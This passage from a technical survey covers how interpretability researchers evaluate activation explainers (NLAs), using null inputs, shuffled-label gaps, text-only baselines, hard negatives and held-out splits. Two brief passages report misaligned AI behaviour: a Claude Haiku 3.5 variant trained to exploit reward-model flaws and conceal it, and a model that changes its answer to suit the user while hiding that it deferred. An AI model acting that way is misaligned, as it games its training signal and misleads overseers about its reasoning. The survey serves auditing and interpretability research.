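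Zhang and Turner also consider a stranger version of the second explanation, based on research into subliminal learning. In that research, a model trained on number sequences from another model picked up that model's favourite animal, although the numbers had no apparent connection with animals. The falsehoods Claude chose might similarly contain traces of the passage that no human reader would notice.

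Hidden traces of this kind seem unlikely to explain most of the score. Denamganaï had another model reword explanations from a released explainer for Qwen2.5-7B while keeping their meaning. The typical rewording moved the reconstruction by only about 2% of its distance from the reconstruction for a different conversation. However, that explainer had not learned from false labels, so the same test on Zhang and Turner's explainer would be more informative.

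Denamganaï's results also help explain why reinforcement learning corrected so little. Making one claim in an explanation false, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright", increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation by 0.06 degrees on average, compared with almost 24 degrees for using the explanation of a different conversation. If correcting a single detail has an equally small effect, it barely raises the explainer's reward.

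The evidence suggests that both explanations contribute. The false labels gave the explainer the correct ending and the approximate subject, and reinforcement learning could then make its use of false details more consistent. To separate the contributions, researchers could delete the quoted ending from the finished false explanations and measure how far the FVE falls. They could also train on false labels that misquote the ending.

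### Starting from quotations

In the online discussion of the study, a reader asked what would happen if the labels were just the last few sentences or tokens of the passage. The reply described a quick experiment with two new explainers, one trained on normal labels and the other to quote the last 64 tokens.

The reconstructor did very well with the exact quotations, reaching an FVE of 0.81, but the explainer was bad at producing them. When the reconstructor used the explainer's own text, the FVE was 0.19 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for normal labels. After reinforcement learning, it was 0.67, indistinguishable from the new control.

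The finished explainer still wrote imitations of the passage instead of descriptions. For a translation of Aristophanes in which a speaker argues that people learn from their enemies, it wrote an old-fashioned speech about friendship and prudence. The speech matched the passage's tone but not its subject, and it ended with the passage's last words, "it will be better for".

This supports Chalnev's suspicion that the starting labels determine which habit the reward strengthens. Training runs that started from normal labels, false labels and quotations used the same target model and reward, but produced three different kinds of text with nearly the same reconstruction score.

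The new control had an FVE of 0.67 instead of 0.70. The reply doesn't explain the difference, but suggests that reinforcement learning may vary from run to run. If so, the gap between 0.70 and 0.68 is too small to show that false labels harm reconstruction. The result of the last-paragraph run is just as hard to distinguish from the control, especially since that run was shorter.

### Faults that training would keep

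All these experiments used one small and fairly old model, with a fifth of the usual documents. Nobody seems to have repeated the false-label run on another model. A larger model might do better, and Anthropic's explainer for Opus 4.6 makes plausible claims far more often, despite a lower FVE than Zhang and Turner's. But the argument about substitutions applies to target models of any size, so a larger model wouldn't make the reward itself higher for true claims than for false ones.

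The experiments suggest that reinforcement learning removes a fault the explainer learned from the labels when that fault takes up space without helping the reconstructor. The mentions of Carthage disappeared because they had nothing to do with the passages. Labels meant to be accurate are more likely to contain faults that depend on the passage, and those faults can help the reconstructor.

Suppose the labelling model writes that an assistant suspects it is being tested whenever a prompt looks like an exam question. Even if the target model suspects nothing, the reconstructor could use the phrase to infer what kind of prompt it was, so the reward would favour keeping it. A small change to Zhang and Turner's method could test for this. Claude would praise Carthage only in labels for passages about trade, and the researchers would check whether the praise lasts longer than 200 updates.

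## Null inputs and baselines that never see the activation

An explainer can write fluent descriptions even if it has learned only what labels usually look like. To find out how much of a description comes from the activation, researchers remove some information from the input, repeat the measurement and compare the results. An input that lacks the relevant information is called a null input.

An NLA's explainer receives only a fixed prompt and one vector. If its explanations of two activations differ by more than sampling randomness would produce, the difference must come from the vectors. It is therefore easy to show that the explanations depend on the activation to some degree, and null inputs and baselines are mainly useful for measuring how strongly they depend on it and which of their claims do. These tests matter more for explainers that answer questions, because the wording of a question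 can suggest an answer.

| Null | What it removes | Expected result | What a failure means | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffled activation–label pairs | The link between activation and label | Higher loss than with true pairs | The explainer has learned only how labels usually read | Reported, for choosing the vector scale |
| Zero vector for the explainer | The whole activation | Vague or incoherent text | Specific claims can appear without any input | Sensible practice |
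| Mean vector for the explainer | Whatever distinguishes one activation from another | Generic text | Claims that are as common here as elsewhere are habits | Sensible practice |
| Random vector for the explainer | Any relation to a passage | Vague or incoherent text | The explainer invents content for meaningless input | Sensible practice; reported as a control for steering |
| Empty or constant text for the reconstructor | Everything specific in the explanation | FVE of 0 or less | The evaluation contains a mistake | Sensible practice; reported for single paragraphs |
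| Reconstructions compared with the wrong activations | The match between explanation and activation | Lower score than for true pairs | The score reflects only what all activations share | Reported |
| Description or answer based on the text alone | Access to the target's internal state | Worse results than the explainer's, if the task depends on the target | The explainer may reveal nothing beyond the passage | Reported |

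### Shuffled labels

In this test, researchers fine-tune two copies of the explainer. One copy learns from the true pairs of activations and labels. For the other, they hand out the same labels at random, so an activation from a recipe may come with a description of a court case. That copy can learn the format, the stock phrases and the most common subjects, but nothing that depends on the activation. The shuffled-label gap is the difference between the final losses:

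gap = L_shuffled − L_true

A gap of zero means that the activations didn't help the explainer predict the labels.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the gap to choose α, the length of the inserted vector, and picked the value with the largest gap. (The formula in their appendix subtracts the losses in the opposite order, but their description makes the intention clear.) They consider the gap cheap but imperfect, because a longer vector can change the loss substantially before training has even begun. These invented losses, in nats per token, show how that could mislead:

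| Length of the inserted vector | Loss on shuffled pairs | Loss on true pairs | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very short | 1.55 | 1.52 | 0.03 |
| Moderate | 1.55 | 1.40 | 0.15 |
| Very long | 1.70 | 1.54 | 0.16 |

The very long vector makes both copies worse at predicting labels, yet it has the largest gap. Someone who looked only at the gap would choose it over the moderate length, which gives the lowest loss on true pairs. This may matter little in practice, because the best value was reasonably stable across the models Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried.

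The gap also gives an estimate of how much information activations and labels share. At the moderate length, the gap for a 100-token label would be 15 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). The copy with true pairs would then typically give the correct label e^15, or about 3.3 million, times as much probability as the copy with shuffled pairs. Identifying one word among 20,000 equally likely ones takes 9.9 nats, so the passage's last word and general subject could account for the whole gap.

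The quantity behind the estimate is the mutual information between the activation h and the label s:

I(h; s) = H(s) − H(s | h)

H(s) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone knows the activation, and H(s | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A perfect predictor would have an average loss per label of H(s) on shuffled pairs and H(s | h) on true pairs. Real explainers exceed these values by some amounts, ε_shuffled and ε_true, so the gap per label is

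gap = I(h; s) + ε_shuffled − ε_true

Suppose the mutual information is 15 nats. If the explainer is still poor at reading vectors, ε_true might be 6 and ε_shuffled 2, and the gap is 11. If the copy trained on shuffled labels has picked up accidental patterns that don't hold for new pairs, ε_shuffled might be 6 and ε_true 2, and the gap is 19. The gap is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the mutual information. H(s) − L_true would be a lower bound, but nobody knows H(s), the exact uncertainty in Claude's labels.

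The calculation also assumes that researchers measure the losses on held-out pairs, because an explainer can lower its loss on the training pairs by memorising their labels, even if those labels are shuffled.

False labels that vary consistently with the passage can share as much information with the activation as true ones, so a large gap doesn't mean that the labels are true. Zhang and Turner found nearly equal losses for normal and false labels, which fits this.

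A stricter version worth trying would exchange labels only between passages on the same subject. Any remaining gap would then have to come from content more specific than the subject.

### Null vectors

Researchers can also give a trained explainer a vector with nothing specific in it and read what it writes. The mean activation is probably the most useful choice, because it contains what activations have in common and its direction is fairly similar to those the explainer was trained on.

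If 30% of an explainer's texts for the mean vector mention a formal academic tone, and 33% of its texts for real activations do too, the explainer mostly produces the phrase regardless of its input, and readers should give it little weight. A claim about Korean court politics that never appears for the mean vector, but regularly appears for passages on that subject, must depend partly on the activation.

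The zero vector is an awkward null input because the usual software divides each activation by its length, which is impossible when the length is zero. Researchers would have to skip that step and give the explainer an input unlike any in its training. A random vector of the usual length avoids the division problem, but its direction probably doesn't resemble that of any real activation either.

If the explainer writes fluent, specific text for null inputs, that is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the explainer ignores real activations. Its training labels never included "nothing to describe", so it had no chance to learn that response.

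In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Hiskias Dingeto removed information without using an artificial vector. Dingeto created passages by filling the slots of a template, then took activations before some slots had appeared, so the activations could not contain those slots' values. The explainers still confidently stated a value for every slot, but they were right no more often than chance on the slots that had not yet appeared.

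A natural way to test an explainer that answers questions is to ask it the same question with a real vector and with a null one. Suppose it answers "yes" to "Is the user Russian?" 70% of the time for activations from Russian users' conversations and 65% of the time for the mean vector. A "yes" then provides almost no evidence about the user, even though the explainer appears to be 70% accurate.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a random vector as a control for steering in their experiment with a reward for even numbers. The vector from the edited explanation raised the share of odd answers more effectively than the random one. The control was necessary because the target model's behaviour on this prompt was brittle, so almost any disturbance might have changed some answers.

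### Null text

An empty explanation, or the same explanation every time, gives the reconstructor no way to distinguish activations. Its output is then a constant vector c, and its average error is

E‖h − c‖² = E‖h − h̄‖² + ‖c − h̄‖²

Here E‖h − h̄‖² is the baseline variance from the definition of the FVE, and ‖c − h̄‖² can't be negative, so a constant text can't have an FVE above 0. If one is measured above 0, the evaluation contains a mistake, such as a mean computed from different documents. A score well below 0 is less worrying, because the reconstructor may never have trained on empty explanations and may output an arbitrary vector for them.

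The LessWrong post *some observations about nla explanations* reports a partial version of this test on an explainer for Gemma 3 12B. When individual paragraphs were removed, only the one about the final token mattered much. Replacing paragraphs with constant ones from a randomly chosen explanation was consistently worse than removing them, because a paragraph about some other passage gives the reconstructor wrong information rather than just less of it. The reconstructor must therefore respond to what the paragraphs contain as well as to their presence.

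*Train the Model, Not the Reader* includes a similar control on the released explainer for Qwen2.5-7B. Paraphrasing the explanations did little harm to reconstruction, but it collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so the format and grammatical words alone were evidently not enough.

Another useful baseline would give the reconstructor only the final token. According to *some observations about nla explanations*, activations at whole words are easy to reconstruct, while those at spaces and punctuation are hard. The author suspects that a word such as "rhythmic" already indicates most of what the model is representing there. If the reconstructor does as well with that single word as with a full explanation, the rest of the explanation adds nothing to the score. Researchers would need to train a separate reconstructor on single tokens to make the comparison fair.

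### Why a raw cosine misleads

The FVE has a null built in, since always predicting the mean scores 0. Cosine similarity has no such zero point. Suppose that all activations have length 1 and that their mean h̄ has a squared length of 0.5. If the activations pointed evenly in all directions, the mean would be zero, so these activations must have a good deal of their direction in common. A system that ignores its input can output the mean scaled to length 1, u = h̄/‖h̄‖, every time. Its average cosine is

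E[h · u] = h̄ · h̄ / ‖h̄‖ = ‖h̄‖ = √0.5 ≈ 0.71

A score of 0.71 therefore requires no information about any particular activation. The same system has a squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.71, or about 0.59, and the baseline variance is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Its FVE is about −0.17. (The FVE is negative because the unscaled mean, which is shorter than u, makes smaller errors.)

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* corrects the cosine with mismatched pairs. Dingeto compares each reconstruction with activations from other passages and calls the average cosine the floor. The corrected score is

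r̃ = (cosine − floor) / (1 − floor)

The subtraction removes the score that reconstructions get without matching their own activation, and the division rescales the result so that a perfect reconstruction still scores 1. If the average cosine is 0.80 for true pairs and 0.60 for mismatched pairs, the corrected score is 0.20/0.40 = 0.50. The system that always outputs u has an average cosine of 0.71 for both true and mismatched pairs, so its corrected score is 0.

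The floor depends on both the reconstructor and the activations, so researchers have to measure it separately for each system. A reconstructor that always outputs nearly the same vector will have a high floor, and the floor is usually lower when the outputs vary with the explanation.

The released explainer for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84 by this measure on web text. That score isn't comparable to the FVE on the explainer's model card, because the two measures have different scales. With a baseline variance of 0.50, the reconstructor in the example has a corrected score of 0.50 but an FVE of 0.20.

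Both measures remove only what the activations in the evaluation have in common. When the mismatched activations come from random web pages, an explanation can score above the floor by getting the topic right.

The choice of passages also affects how well the mean predicts the activations. If the activations have a variance of 0.50, an average squared error of 0.15 gives an FVE of 0.70. On a set of similar maths problems, the variance might be only 0.12, and the same error would give an FVE of −0.25. Guessing the mean every time would then give a lower error than using the explanations, even though they may correctly describe each passage as a maths problem. Researchers should therefore recompute the null for every kind of text they test on.

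### Answers from the text alone

Text-only baselines are the strictest of these tests because they keep the whole passage and remove only access to the target's internal state. A model reads the passage and describes it or answers questions about it, and researchers compare its results with the explainer's.

The passage and the target's weights fully determine an activation. To give a reader information beyond the passage, an explainer has to reveal what the weights contributed, such as a fact the target recalled or a conclusion it drew. Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues looked for such contributions in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025, published at ICML 2026). They call information privileged if it is accessible through a model's internal states but not through prompting.

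They tested two explainers. Patchscopes needs no training. It inserts a single activation into a copy of the target model, which then continues a prompt such as "The name of the city is". The other explainer is fine-tuned on the LatentQA data using Pan and colleagues' method, and it receives the activations from every token of the passage.

The task came from earlier evaluations of these methods. The explainer had to complete facts in six categories, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For the baseline, the same model read the passage and the question as ordinary text, with no activations. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared within 20 tokens. These are the average accuracies:

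| | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Patchscopes did worst, even though it produced one output for each layer of the explainer and needed only one of them to be correct. The trained explainer beat the baseline in some categories. With Llama, it named the athlete's sport in 84% of cases, compared with 76% for the baseline, but it named a dish's country of origin in 45%, compared with 58% for the baseline.

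These results show that the task doesn't require privileged information. An explainer could recover "United States" from the activations and then supply "dollar" from its own memory. The results don't show that the explainers ignored the activations, which were their only source of information about the passage.

A further experiment supports this possibility. Millicent Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a passage from its activations. An ordinary Llama model then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. It averaged 64% correct over the six categories, the same as the trained explainer. Reconstruction was less successful from a single activation. Using text from the better reconstruction model, Llama then answered 31% of questions correctly, compared with 38% for Patchscopes.

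### When the explainer answers from its own knowledge

To separate the target's knowledge from the explainer's, Millicent Li and colleagues invented people with six attributes each, including a country and a favourite food. They fine-tuned the target on biographies of these people and interviews with them, but did not teach the explainer about them.

In one version of the data, the attributes matched stereotypes associated with the names. The trained explainer named the correct country in 72% of cases, compared with 36% for the text-only baseline. When the researchers shuffled the attributes so that names no longer predicted them, the explainer's accuracy fell to 3%, and its answers agreed better with the original stereotypes than with what the target had learned. In a version with invented names and invented attributes, every method scored 0 on all six attributes.

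They then taught the explainer about the invented world too, using a larger set of people and at most ten possible values for each attribute. It now gave some correct answers, and the important comparison is between a target that had learned the same facts and one that had not. Averaging the published accuracies over the six attributes gives:

| | Target knows the people | Target doesn't know them |
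| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on LatentQA | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Patchscopes | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The explainers did about equally well with a target that never learned the facts. They should have done much worse, because that target can't have encoded the facts in its activations. With so few possible values, guessing probably accounts for part of the accuracy, but neither explainer seems to have gained anything from the target's knowledge.

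The scores of 0 in the invented world are harder to interpret, because they may partly reflect the difficulty of the task or activations that did not contain the attributes in a readable form. In the larger dataset, a linear probe trained on the target's activations was correct in only about 25% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing among ten equally common values. An explainer that had not been exposed to the invented words would also have had to spell them out from the vector.

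The study covers models with about 8 billion parameters and does not test NLAs. But it shows that an accurate answer can come from the explainer's memory, and NLAs could have the same problem because they also start out as complete language models.

### Text-only descriptions for the reconstructor

For NLAs, the corresponding baseline is a description by a model that has read the passage but not the activation. *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward*, a LessWrong post, mentions an earlier LessWrong post that tested this baseline. According to that summary, a model without access to the activation could make up a description from which the activation could be reconstructed about as well as from the real explainer's text. The summary gives no numbers or details of the setup, so it is unclear how large any remaining difference is.

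The result is plausible because the warm-start labels are also text-only descriptions, and AlexWortega's reconstructor did better with them than with text the explainer wrote after the warm start.

Reinforcement learning makes the comparison harder. Zhang and Turner's finished explainer scored higher than Claude's labels had at the start of that stage, but the reconstructor had meanwhile kept training on the explainer's style, which put the labels at a disadvantage. A fair comparison would train a new reconstructor on text-only descriptions of the same length, with the same number of updates. If it matched the NLA, the reconstruction score would not be evidence that the explanations contain more than a good reading of the passage.

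### The case for explainers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They expect a language model with the full input to score highly on all five of their quantitative evaluations. But they use the evaluations to compare NLAs with each other, especially at different points in training, and not to show that NLAs do something other methods can't, so a high score from a text-only baseline doesn't undermine that use.

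They also point out that a reader of the whole text could combine clues from an entire conversation and conclude that it is a test, even though the target never made the connection. They speculate that an explainer is less able to draw its own conclusions because it has only one activation. This argument is a good reason not to treat a text-only answer as evidence about the target, but a weaker reason to trust the explainer, which can still add facts from memory.

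An explainer's correct answers are more persuasive when the text doesn't contain them. For example, the explainer by Karvonen and colleagues sometimes named a secret word that wasn't in the text. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from explanations of its own activations than from the text, which also counts in favour of explainers.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a less controlled example, in which early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, the explanations mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. In one transcript, "Russian" appeared in the explanations before the user mentioned vodka, the first obvious clue. The researchers later found faulty training examples that paired English prompts with responses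 in another language.

Most readers of the English prompt would have little reason to expect Russian, but the model seems to have reacted to subtle clues in the text, and another language model might notice them too. An easy text-only control would be to give the same partial transcripts to a model without this fault and count how often it mentions the language of the eventual answer.

One auditing experiment used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models (the systems that score answers during training) and to conceal that it was doing so. Auditing agents with an NLA could discover the hidden motive without access to the training data. But the explainer started as a copy of this modified model, so its weights already contained information about the flaws. It could have mentioned them from memory, as Millicent Li and colleagues'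 results would suggest.

NLAs that read a later layer did not mention reward models in this way, although they often mentioned the model's individual biases. This counts against that explanation. If all the NLAs started from the same weights, they had the same stored knowledge, so the difference probably came from the activations, though differences between training runs could also have contributed.

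Millicent Li and colleagues propose a test that would better distinguish information in the target's activation from the explainer's own knowledge. Researchers would collect questions that the target and the explainer answer differently when both read the same text. If the explainer switched to the target's answer after receiving the target's activation, its own knowledge could not easily explain the switch.

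## Testing whether explanations tell activations apart

An explainer that writes only "a cooking recipe" for every activation from a recipe, and names the topic just as briefly for other texts, would pass most null tests. Its explanations are more informative than an empty text because they let the reconstructor output the average recipe activation instead of the average of all activations. But nobody could use them to tell two recipes apart.

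The FVE doesn't rule this out either. If h̄ₖ is the mean activation for topic k, the baseline variance has two parts:

E‖h − h̄‖² = E‖h̄ₖ − h̄‖² + E‖h − h̄ₖ‖²

The first part measures how much the topics differ from one another, and the second measures how much activations on the same topic differ. An explanation that names only the topic can remove at most the first part. If the total is 0.50 and the topics account for 0.18 of it, such explanations can reach an FVE of 0.36, which is a normal score after the warm start.

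A distinguishability test directly checks whether an explanation can be used to tell its own activation apart from others. A good score means more when the other activations are more similar to that activation.

### Random candidates

In *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev had the explainer describe 1,000 activations and the reconstructor turn each description back into a vector. Of the 1,000 activations, the original was the nearest to the reconstructed vector in 95.7% of cases and among the nearest five in 99.1%. Random guessing would succeed 0.1% and 0.5% of the time, respectively. Chalnev concludes that the cycle works but does not conclude that the descriptions are good.

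For example, suppose a pool contains 1,000 passages, five on each of 200 topics. An explanation that names only the topic leaves five candidates. Choosing among them at random gives the right passage 20% of the time, 200 times the chance rate, and the right passage is always in the top five. An explanation would need more than the topic to score 95.7% in such a pool, but one distinctive word might be enough.

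Denamganaï tested the released explainer for Qwen2.5-7B on 40 conversations. The reconstructor picked out the right activation among the 40 in 95% of cases, against 2.5% by chance. Denamganaï also compared each activation's own explanation with eight explanations from other conversations. The activation's own explanation gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons, against 50% by chance. But because these comparisons come from only 40 conversations, up to about 7% of all conversations could still produce a failure.

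These tests rely on the reconstructor, which may use conventions that a human reader would miss. Lek and colleagues instead gave each explanation to a separate language model, which had to choose the passage's true continuation from ten candidates. With Anthropic's released explainers, it chose correctly in 96.6% to 99.0% of cases, compared with 10% by chance. A private code between the explainer and the reconstructor can't explain this result. But if the other nine continuations come from unrelated documents, knowing the topic and the last few words will usually be enough to pick the right one.

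### Candidates on the same topic

A harder version of the test draws all the candidates from one topic. If all five are recipes, the explanation "a cooking recipe" succeeds 20% of the time, which is the chance level. Any higher score must come from more specific information.

Neither Chalnev nor Denamganaï reports such a test. Running one would require little more than sorting the existing passages by subject, and it would also show how quickly the score falls as the candidates become more similar.

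Two recipes still differ in many ways, such as their ingredients, their style and the word at which the text stops. Telling their activations apart therefore doesn't show which detail the explanation contained. To test for a particular detail, researchers need inputs that are alike in most other respects.

### Hard negatives

Lek and colleagues illustrate this with the sentences "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Both contain the same words, but the answer to "Who lent the book?" is different for each. An explanation that mentions only the lending of a book fits both. The explanation of the second sentence is a hard negative for the first, meaning that it explains a very similar input for which the question being tested has a different answer.

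They built their pairs from 12 classification datasets, with 112 texts from each. Within each dataset, they looked for texts that share much of their wording, and for each pair they wrote one question that has a different answer for each text. Some questions are about facts, others about language or evaluation. No text appears in more than one pair, so the 658 pairs cover 1,316 of the 1,344 texts.

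The explainer receives the activation at the last token of each text. The reader, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then receives an explanation, the question and the two possible answers, but not the text. Lek and colleagues record the probability it assigns to the correct answer, scaled so that the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1. They ask each question with the answers in both orders because the reader may be biased toward one option letter.

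Let y be the correct answer for a text, z its own explanation and z′ the hard negative. The score, called the hard-negative separation, is a log-probability ratio:

separation = ln [ p(y | z) / p(y | z′) ]

Lek and colleagues also ask the question without any explanation, which divides the separation into two parts:

gain = ln [ p(y | z) / p(y | no explanation) ]

penalty = ln [ p(y | no explanation) / p(y | z′) ]

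The gain measures how much the right explanation helps, and the penalty measures how much the wrong one misleads. Suppose the reader gives the correct answer, "Alice", a probability of 0.9 with the right explanation, 0.5 with none and 0.3 with the hard negative. The gain is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 and the penalty is ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.51. The separation is 1.10 nats, so the correct answer is three times as probable with the right explanation as with the hard negative.

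Lek and colleagues ran the test on explainers for three open models:

| Nats | After the warm start | Later in reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain | 0.19 to 0.29 | 0.31 to 0.49 |
| Penalty | 0.44 to 0.83 | 0.91 to 1.86 |
| Separation | about 0.6 to 1.1 | 1.2 to 2.4 |

The separation reached the higher range within the first few hundred updates, and both parts levelled off after about 200. Without an explanation, the reader scored at chance on every pair, so the questions alone didn't reveal the answers.

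Most of the separation comes from the penalty, but this is partly a matter of arithmetic. Since the reader starts from 0.5, the gain can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, while the penalty has no upper limit. The hard negative for one text is also the right explanation for the other. In the example, a reader that gives "Alice" 0.3 after reading the explanation of the second sentence gives "Bob" 0.7, and "Bob" is the correct answer for that sentence. If m₁ and m₂ are the probabilities that the two explanations give to their own correct answers, the average separation for the pair is

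½ [ ln(m₁ / (1 − m₂)) + ln(m₂ / (1 − m₁)) ] = ½ [ ln(m₁ / (1 − m₁)) + ln(m₂ / (1 − m₂)) ]

The right-hand side is the average log-odds of the correct answer when the reader has the right explanation. The penalty therefore measures the same explanations as the gain and isn't separate evidence. The penalty grows quickly when the reader is very confident. If the reader gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, an explanation contributes a gain of 0.68 for its own text and a penalty of 3.9 for the other.

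A few near-certain answers can raise the average considerably. If the reader had been equally confident about every pair, a gain of 0.49 would mean a probability of 0.82 and a penalty of 1.00. The highest reported penalty is 1.86, so the reader must have been much more confident about some pairs than others. The percentage of questions the reader answers correctly would show how widespread its success is.

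### What the labels achieve on their own

An explainer that ignored its activation would have an expected separation of zero, because neither explanation in a pair would be more likely to favour the correct answer. The explainers in these runs were fine-tuned on labels written by the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and they scored well above zero before reinforcement learning began. Fine-tuning had therefore taught them to report details that two similar texts don't share.

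A separation of 0.6 to 1.1 nats means that the reader typically favoured the correct answer by odds of between 1.8 to 1 and 3 to 1. After reinforcement learning, the odds were between 3.3 to 1 and 11 to 1. The labels alone therefore account for roughly half of the final separation in nats.

Reinforcement learning can seem to contribute less when explanations are tested with ordinary classification questions. For Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that accuracy on such questions rose only from 83% to 86% during training. This may be because the questions can often be answered from the topic or tone, which an explainer can usually convey after the warm start. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different target models and questions.

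The separation may have increased because the explainer extracts more details from the activation, or because it states the same details more definitely. If "Alice probably lent the book" becomes "Alice lent the book", the reader will be more confident, and the score will rise if the statement is right.

A useful addition would be to give the reader the original labels instead of the explainer's text. If the labels scored much higher, the warm-started explainer would be failing to reproduce details in its training data. If they scored about the same, better labels might improve the starting point.

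### False versions of the same explanation

Denamganaï's one-claim edits, such as "copyright" for "trademark", allow a different type of close comparison because they change the explanation instead of the input. They leave at least 96% of the tokens unchanged. Many of the edits only substituted a near-synonym, so Denamganaï kept the 48% that a language model confirmed had changed the meaning.

The original explanation gave a closer reconstruction than the altered one in 60.2% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 47.1% to 72.8%), which is compatible with the 50% expected from guessing. With the altered explanations, matching still identified the correct activation among the 40 in 94.9% of cases, practically the same as with the originals. Random-candidate matching therefore can't detect a false claim of this kind.

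Denamganaï's test had only 35 usable conversations, so it could have missed a moderate effect. By the usual standard (5% significance and an 80% chance of detection), the smallest detectable effect is about 2.8 standard errors. The standard error was 6.7 percentage points, so the true success rate would have to be at least about 69% for the test to meet that standard. Detecting a true rate of 60% would take roughly 120 conversations.

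For a test with n independent pairs and one guess per pair, the standard error at chance is 0.5/√n, and the smallest detectable difference from 50% is about 1.4/√n:

| Independent pairs | Smallest success rate the test can reliably detect |
| --- | --- |
| 35 | 74% |
| 55 | 69% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 658 | 55% |

Denamganaï's test does a little better than the first row because it averages up to eight comparisons per conversation. Lek and colleagues could detect small effects with all 658 of their pairs, but each of their datasets has only about 55, so they would need a large effect to show that an explainer conveys, say, grammatical tense.

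Large lineups make it much easier to beat chance. With 40 candidates and 40 trials, guessing gives one correct match on average, so even four would be statistically significant. In these tests, how similar the candidates are matters more than whether the result is significant.

Another reason for caution about the 60.2% is that Denamganaï assumes the original explanation is true. But Lek and colleagues judged more than 90% of the checkable claims from the released explainer for this model to be unsupported or contradicted. If the original claim is false, there is little reason to expect it to beat another false claim.

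The reconstructor is also poorly suited to detecting such small differences. A single false claim barely increases its error, because changing one token moves the output by only 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error of about 22 degrees. In a separate test, a small classifier trained on the reconstructor's output distinguished original explanations from superficially altered ones with a score of 0.903, compared with 0.533 for cosine similarity (0.5 is chance). The output may therefore contain information that the standard comparison doesn't use, but Denamganaï has not yet tried the classifier on the false versions.

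The training objective gives the explainer no direct reason to do better, because it scores one explanation against one activation and never compares a true explanation with a false one. Denamganaï suggests adding a term that does. A standard form of such a loss is

max(0, γ − s₀ + max_k s_k)

where s₀ is the score of the true explanation, s_k is the score of false version k, and γ is a required margin. The loss is zero only when the true explanation beats every false one by at least γ. In practice, this training would have to use claims that researchers can check against the text.

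### How a score can mislead

The negatives may be easier than intended. Lek and colleagues used 98% of their texts and allowed each only one partner, so many texts probably didn't get their closest match. If a film review is paired with a review of a very different film, the reader may be able to tell them apart from an explanation that only indicates the genre. Researchers could check for this by giving the reader only a description of each text's topic. The separation should then be close to zero, and they should discard pairs for which it isn't.

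Explanations also tend to quote the last words before the activation. If one text ends "the book belonged to Alice" and the other "the book belonged to Bob", an explainer that repeats the final token gives the reader the answer without conveying anything else about the sentence. Using pairs of texts that end with the same dozen words would largely prevent this. Removing quotations from the explanations would be simpler but would also remove legitimate information.

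Text inversion gives activation oracles a similar advantage, but *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* includes a comparison in which the nearby words don't contain the answer. In one set of transcripts, the model changed its answer to suit the user and then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't reliably distinguish this reasoning from reasoning in which the model hadn't deferred to the user. An auditor would need an explainer to make this kind of distinction. Lek and colleagues' questions don't test for it, because the texts contain the answers.

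A low score can also have several causes. Bazzani and Mossing point out that the activation may lack the information, reconstruction may not reward the explainer for reporting it, or the explainer may not have learned to report it yet. On two of their evaluations, detecting the influence of a misleading hint and estimating a blogger's age, neither longer training nor extra input helped much after the first 100 updates. They suspect that the activations contain little of the relevant information. For hard negatives, a linear probe could help separate these causes. If a probe can answer the question from the activations but the reader can't answer it from the explanations, the problem lies with the explainer or the reader.

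A high score doesn't show that an explanation is true, even when the negatives are well matched. Šekrst and Geld object that text can identify an activation without describing it correctly, and their objection also applies when a reader does the identifying. For example, Chalnev's explanation is about Sarah and her marbles, but in the original text Alice gives apples to Bob. Suppose a reader uses this explanation to tell the original from a text in which Bob gives the apples to Alice. Asked who gave something away, the reader would probably choose Alice, because the giver in the explanation is female. That answer would be correct, and the explanation would get full credit even though the text mentions neither Sarah nor marbles.

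## Evaluating on held-out text, tasks and models

An explainer can pass a distinguishability test more easily if it was trained on the test passages, because it can use the activation only to identify the passage and then reproduce what it memorised of the label. Researchers therefore need held-out evaluations, which use documents, tasks or target models that were not used at any stage of training.

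Test material can leak into any stage of NLA training, and into the choice of settings such as the layer and when to stop. If researchers use a set of documents to choose a checkpoint, that set can't also provide an unbiased final score.

| What to hold out | From which stage | What can go wrong otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Fine-tuning of either model, reinforcement learning, choice of settings | The explainer recalls labels from the same document |
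| Domains, such as chat or code | The labels and the text for reinforcement learning | A good score on web pages hides poor explanations of chats |
| Questions | The labelling prompt and any question-answering data | The explainer has learned to mention exactly what the test covers |
| Target behaviours | The explainer's training data and starting weights | The explainer describes a behaviour from memory |
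| The judge | The writing of labels | The judge accepts mistakes that the labelling model also makes |

The judge may share the labeling model's errors, which is easy to overlook. Zhang and Turner, for example, used Claude models both to write the labels and to score the explanations. If Claude tended to mistake satire for news, the explainer would learn the same mistake and the judge would mark it correct. Lek and colleagues reduced this risk by using a Qwen model for the labels and a DeepSeek model as the judge.

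### Splitting by document

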